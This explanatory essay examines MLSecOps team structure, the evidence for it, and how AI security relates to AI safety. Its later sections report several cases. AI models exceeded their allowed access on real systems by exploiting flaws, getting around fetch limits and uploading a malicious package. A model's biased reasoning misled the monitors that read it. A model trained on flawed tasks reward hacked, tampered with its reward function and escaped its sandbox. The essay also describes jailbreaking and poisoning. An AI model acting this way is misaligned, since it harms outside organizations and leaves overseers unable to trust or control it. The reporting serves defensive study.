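The opening article in Kelley and McCarthy's series presents MLSecOps as an extension of DevSecOps, but their article on agents calls the two "previously separate domains" that must converge. The latter article also says that a company that practiced only MLSecOps would miss ordinary flaws in its APIs and databases. That claim is hard to reconcile with Swanson's Forbes article, in which MLSecOps covers code and systems as well as data and models.

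The accounts are consistent if the opening article is about principles and the article on agents is about staffing. Two teams can follow the same principles and still work separately, and Kelley and McCarthy write that traditional organizations often have separate security workflows for applications and AI. On this reading, the separation is the problem, and giving the machine learning side its own name, team and tools could make it worse.

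The best reason for a distinct discipline is that some of the knowledge is specialized. OpenSSF points out that many attacks on models have only probabilistic defenses, which are weak against an attacker who can try many times. Engineers used to fixing a bug and closing the ticket have to learn to think about failure rates instead. Kelley notes in SC Media's *MLSecOps* that each retraining can also introduce a new vulnerability. Appointing a specialist would also make someone responsible for Givental's hot potato. Dehghanpisheh said that companies had begun to appoint and fund directors of AI security, though his company, Protect AI, had an interest in that trend.

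Walton argued for training existing staff, and expects DevSecOps staff to adapt because they have "all the prerequisite capabilities". Walton also thinks companies should set up ordinary security first and borrow as much as they can from familiar software processes. Stanley said that CISA considers AI to be software. The attacks on MLflow and MONAI Label also support training existing staff, since a DevSecOps engineer would already know the remedies. A separate MLSecOps team would add another handoff where people can misunderstand each other.

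OpenSSF takes a middle position. It treats MLSecOps as a layer on top of existing security, and advises companies to recruit specialists or train their staff if they lack the expertise.

Training existing staff looks like a better default than hiring specialists. The hospital's agent needs narrow permissions more than it needs an expert on poisoning, and a security engineer can learn the basics of prompt injection quickly. A company that trains large models on data from the web has a much stronger reason to hire specialists. Either way, the machine learning staff need security training too. OpenSSF, citing a 2024 survey, reports that data scientists and machine learning engineers know much less about security on average than conventional software developers.

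### Evidence from companies and surveys

The series' main practical evidence is a single case in Protect AI's *Secure by Design for AI* (2025). It concerns an unnamed healthcare diagnostics company with over 2,000 patient centers, whose clinicians use generative AI every day. The company inventoried its models, monitored their inputs and outputs, ran automated attacks on them, and prepared to roll back any model that an attacker compromised. Kelley and McCarthy report that the company met US Food and Drug Administration requirements, sped up innovation and significantly reduced its risk of security incidents.

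They give no measurements for any of these results. Readers can't tell how many vulnerabilities the tests found, whether incidents became rarer, or how a similar company did without the program. The company is unnamed, so readers can't ask it either. One of the lessons is that purpose-built AI security tools are necessary, and Protect AI sold such tools.

The case also has little to do with joint teams. Kelley and McCarthy mention communication between clinical, technical and compliance teams, but they don't describe security and machine learning staff reviewing a system together. If anything, the case supports extending existing security, because the company added its AI controls to the governance it already had.

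Independent research gives some support to the idea that each team knows only part of the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an interview study of 28 organizations, found that practitioners lacked the tools to protect machine learning systems or to detect and respond to attacks on them. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners and found that respondents' prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how they perceived the threats.

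*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two professions. Among 12 professionals, a background in security was correlated with concern about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning was not. The sample was tiny, and the researchers recruited some participants at a cybersecurity conference in 2023. Ten of the 12 had worked in machine learning, leaving only two for comparison. The p-value for machine learning work experience was 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so one different answer might have changed the result.

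None of these studies compares joint teams with separate ones, and no published study appears to. Researchers could run one without much difficulty. They could build an agent with a few dozen planted flaws, some in the model, some in the software and some that depend on both, and give it to pairs of two security engineers, two machine learning engineers, or one of each. If Kelley and McCarthy are right, the mixed pairs should find more of the flaws that depend on both. If two security engineers with a day's training in prompt injection did just as well, companies could avoid reorganizing their teams.

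## How MLSecOps relates to AI safety

An experiment like that would count only flaws that an attacker could use, so it belongs to AI security, the work of protecting AI systems from people who try to attack, steal or misuse them. AI safety means preventing AI systems from causing harm, including harm that comes from a system's own errors or aims when nobody is attacking it.

Suppose the hospital's model leaves a patient's allergy out of a summary. This is a security failure if a stranger hid an instruction in the referral letter, and a safety failure if the model just missed the allergy with no attack involved. Training may also have rewarded the model for short summaries, teaching it to drop whatever made them longer. The doctor would see the same summary in all three cases, but filtering letters for hidden text would prevent only the first.

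Some security failures have little to do with safety. A competitor who copies the hospital's model harms the hospital without harming a patient.

### Where security and safety overlap

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons. A user who writes a prompt that gets past the refusal has "jailbroken" the model. The refusal is a safety measure and the user is an adversary, so jailbreaking belongs to both AI safety and security. Slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Case Studies in AI Ethics* (2026) put jailbreaking under the same heading as prompt injection. Attackers can also remove safeguards during training. Souly and colleagues did this with poisoned examples that taught a model to answer harmful requests after a trigger.

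McCarthy's interview with Sander Schulhoff is about this overlap. It opened the podcast's third season on 18 September 2024 under the title *Generative AI Prompt Hacking and Its Impact on AI Security & Safety*. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition to attack language models with prompts. According to the episode notes, such competitions improve "AI safety and security". ITSPmagazine's *Generative AI and Large Language Model (LLM) Prompt Hacking*, another interview with Schulhoff, presents the same work as a way to improve AI security alone.

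McCarthy's episode notes use "safety" and "security" together without defining either. That is reasonable for prompt hacking, where the distinction hardly matters. But the notes are not grounds for inferring a view about failures that involve no hacker, or about whether AI threatens human survival.

A later interview in Lenny's Newsletter, *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, sums up Schulhoff's findings as "the guardrails companies are buying don't actually work". Guardrails are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. The notes to McCarthy's interview link to a free tool of roughly this kind, Protect AI's LLM Guard.

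### Does "trusted AI" make MLSecOps a safety framework?

Of the community's five domains, trusted AI (fairness, bias and explainability) deals most directly with harm that can occur without an attacker. The hospital could test for bias by comparing how often the model omits important details for different groups of patients. For explainability, it could have the system link each line of a summary to the sentence in the letter that supports it.

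The MLSecOps Podcast covers these subjects alongside security. In one episode, Keith Hoodlet of the security firm Trail of Bits discusses prompt injection, bias testing and compliance. Swanson separated them from security more clearly in the Snyk interview, asking first how companies can reduce the risks to their models "from ethics, trust, and bias" and then how they protect those models.

The two can also conflict. The Edinburgh slides include a question for students about a car insurer whose regulator orders it to publish its pricing model where anyone can use it. Publication would let outsiders check whether the prices are fair, but it would also let a dishonest customer try false answers until the price fell.

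Trusted AI mostly adds to the list of concerns. Kelley and McCarthy's process begins with threat modeling, which looks for possible attackers, but a biased model can do harm without an attacker. A fairness test can show how often a model makes mistakes and which patients they affect, but it won't show what an agent will do when a restriction keeps it from finishing a task. A safety framework would need a way to find that out and a rule for which findings should stop a release.

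Still, the security work is useful for fairness. If the summaries are worse for one clinic's patients, the records of the training data's sources may show that the clinic supplied hardly any letters.

### Should companies separate security from safety?

In *EP224 Protecting the Learning Machines*, released on 12 May 2025, the hosts of Google's cloud security podcast asked Diana Kelley how companies can balance security logging with privacy, and whether they need to "decouple security from safety or privacy". The episode's reading list covers both safety and security failures, with one article about an airline that was liable for its chatbot's bad advice and another about ChatGPT revealing sensitive data when told to repeat a word forever.

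In their joint writing, Kelley and McCarthy treat security and safety together. Their article on agents describes a bank whose AI system mislabels a customer's payments without any attacker involved, and they propose the same layers of protection against this failure as against prompt injection.

An investigator who wants to know why an allergy disappeared needs the letter and the summary, whether the cause was an attack or a mistake. A hospital could therefore keep one log to investigate both, protected as well as its patient records. But it should record attacks and mistakes separately, because blocking a sender won't correct a model that makes mistakes on its own.

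### A case without an attacker

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL shorteners to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

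Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the server belonged to a university and the form to a police department. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes from the form, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 offered information about a homicide: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields empty.

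For the university, this was an ordinary intrusion that fixing the flaw would have prevented. Anthropic has a harder problem because its own model carried out the intrusion.

Anthropic nevertheless responded first with a security measure. Rijo reports that the company cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. Anthropic says the tools blocked every case in the report. According to IANS, the disclosures also prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

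The controls from Kelley and McCarthy's articles would have helped with most of this. A list of approved sites could have kept Claude off the university's server. A person approving every form before it was sent would presumably have noticed the false claim to have seen someone in the area. Shortened URLs need a check on where they finally lead. If the fetch tool's limits applied only to the first address, its weakness was much the same as the redirect flaw in MLflow.

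The token cases are harder because a request with a working token looks legitimate, and the site may well be on the approved list. A monitor would have to check whether Claude was entitled to use that token for that task.

These controls also prevent some legitimate work. Some evaluations need internet access because they grade Claude on real-world tasks, so Anthropic can't run them while access is off. A company that sells a web-browsing agent can't cut it off from the web.

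Rijo points out that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred, so the October report can't show how common this behavior is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a rate for a more serious case, a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that are in place for ordinary users. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

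### Why the models worked around restrictions

Permissions, monitoring and approval limit what a model can do, but they don't change its reasons for attempting an action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this point about containment and monitoring. Anthropic wrote it on 31 August, after incidents more serious than those in the October report, and its analysis of the more serious incidents is the best available evidence about those reasons.

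In four incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected by mistake. Anthropic was most worried by Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

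Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test that explanation, Anthropic changed the evidence the model saw and reran it from chosen points in the record. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same results without the earlier history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

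Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

This difference matters for MLSecOps. A clear statement of which systems are off limits, which any good threat model should produce, might have stopped Opus 4.7. It seems less likely to have stopped Mythos 5, which interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses the term recklessness for a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

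Biased reasoning can also defeat a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught this kind of behavior reliably. The missed incident is relevant to any company that relies on a second model to read the first one's explanations.

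The October cases are milder, and the same diagnosis may not fit all of them, because a model can try a URL shortener without believing it is in a simulation.

### Can a secure pipeline produce a harmful model?

Security agencies have good grounds for putting security first. In November 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and partners in other countries published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which calls cyber security a precondition for the safety, privacy, fairness and reliability of AI systems. An attacker who poisons the data or swaps the model file can undo safety training, and a safety test no longer applies if somebody replaces the model afterwards. Anthropic's four incidents also support the agencies' position, since the company believes none would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

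But security does not guarantee safety, even if it is a precondition for it. Anthropic's August article describes an experiment in which training itself caused the harm. Much of a model's training consists of automatically scored practice tasks. Sometimes a model finds a way to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own practice environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. It then tested the model in simulated scenarios, with another language model simulating the outside systems.

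The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated infrastructure. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training behaved better, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

No attacker had tampered with those environments. An AI bill of materials could have listed every one correctly, and the signature on the finished model would have been valid. The experiment is good evidence that a secure pipeline can produce a dangerous model, but weaker evidence about the real incidents, because Anthropic had deliberately concentrated the flawed tasks. The company's later investigation found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

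Part of Anthropic's remedy resembles the work of an MLSecOps team. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, set a specification for them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which security teams also do. MLSecOps teams could adopt this work by checking whether a model could cheat at each training task, as well as who supplied the task and whether anyone had tampered with it.

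Permissions are least useful when a harmful act requires the same access as the job itself. Anthropic uses the term agentic misalignment for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. In one of its case studies, an agent mislabels a transcript. An agent needs permission to label transcripts to do that job, and no access rule can distinguish an honest label from a dishonest one. The four break-ins were not cases of agentic misalignment, because Anthropic found no goals in them beyond the assigned task.

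Changing what a model tends to do takes further training. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that the environment was simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

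A hospital can't retrain a supplier's model, but it can use one of Anthropic's new tests, which gives an agent a task it can't complete within its permitted scope. The hospital could ask its agent to summarize a fictional patient's record that the agent's account can't open, and see whether the agent reports the problem or tries to get access another way.
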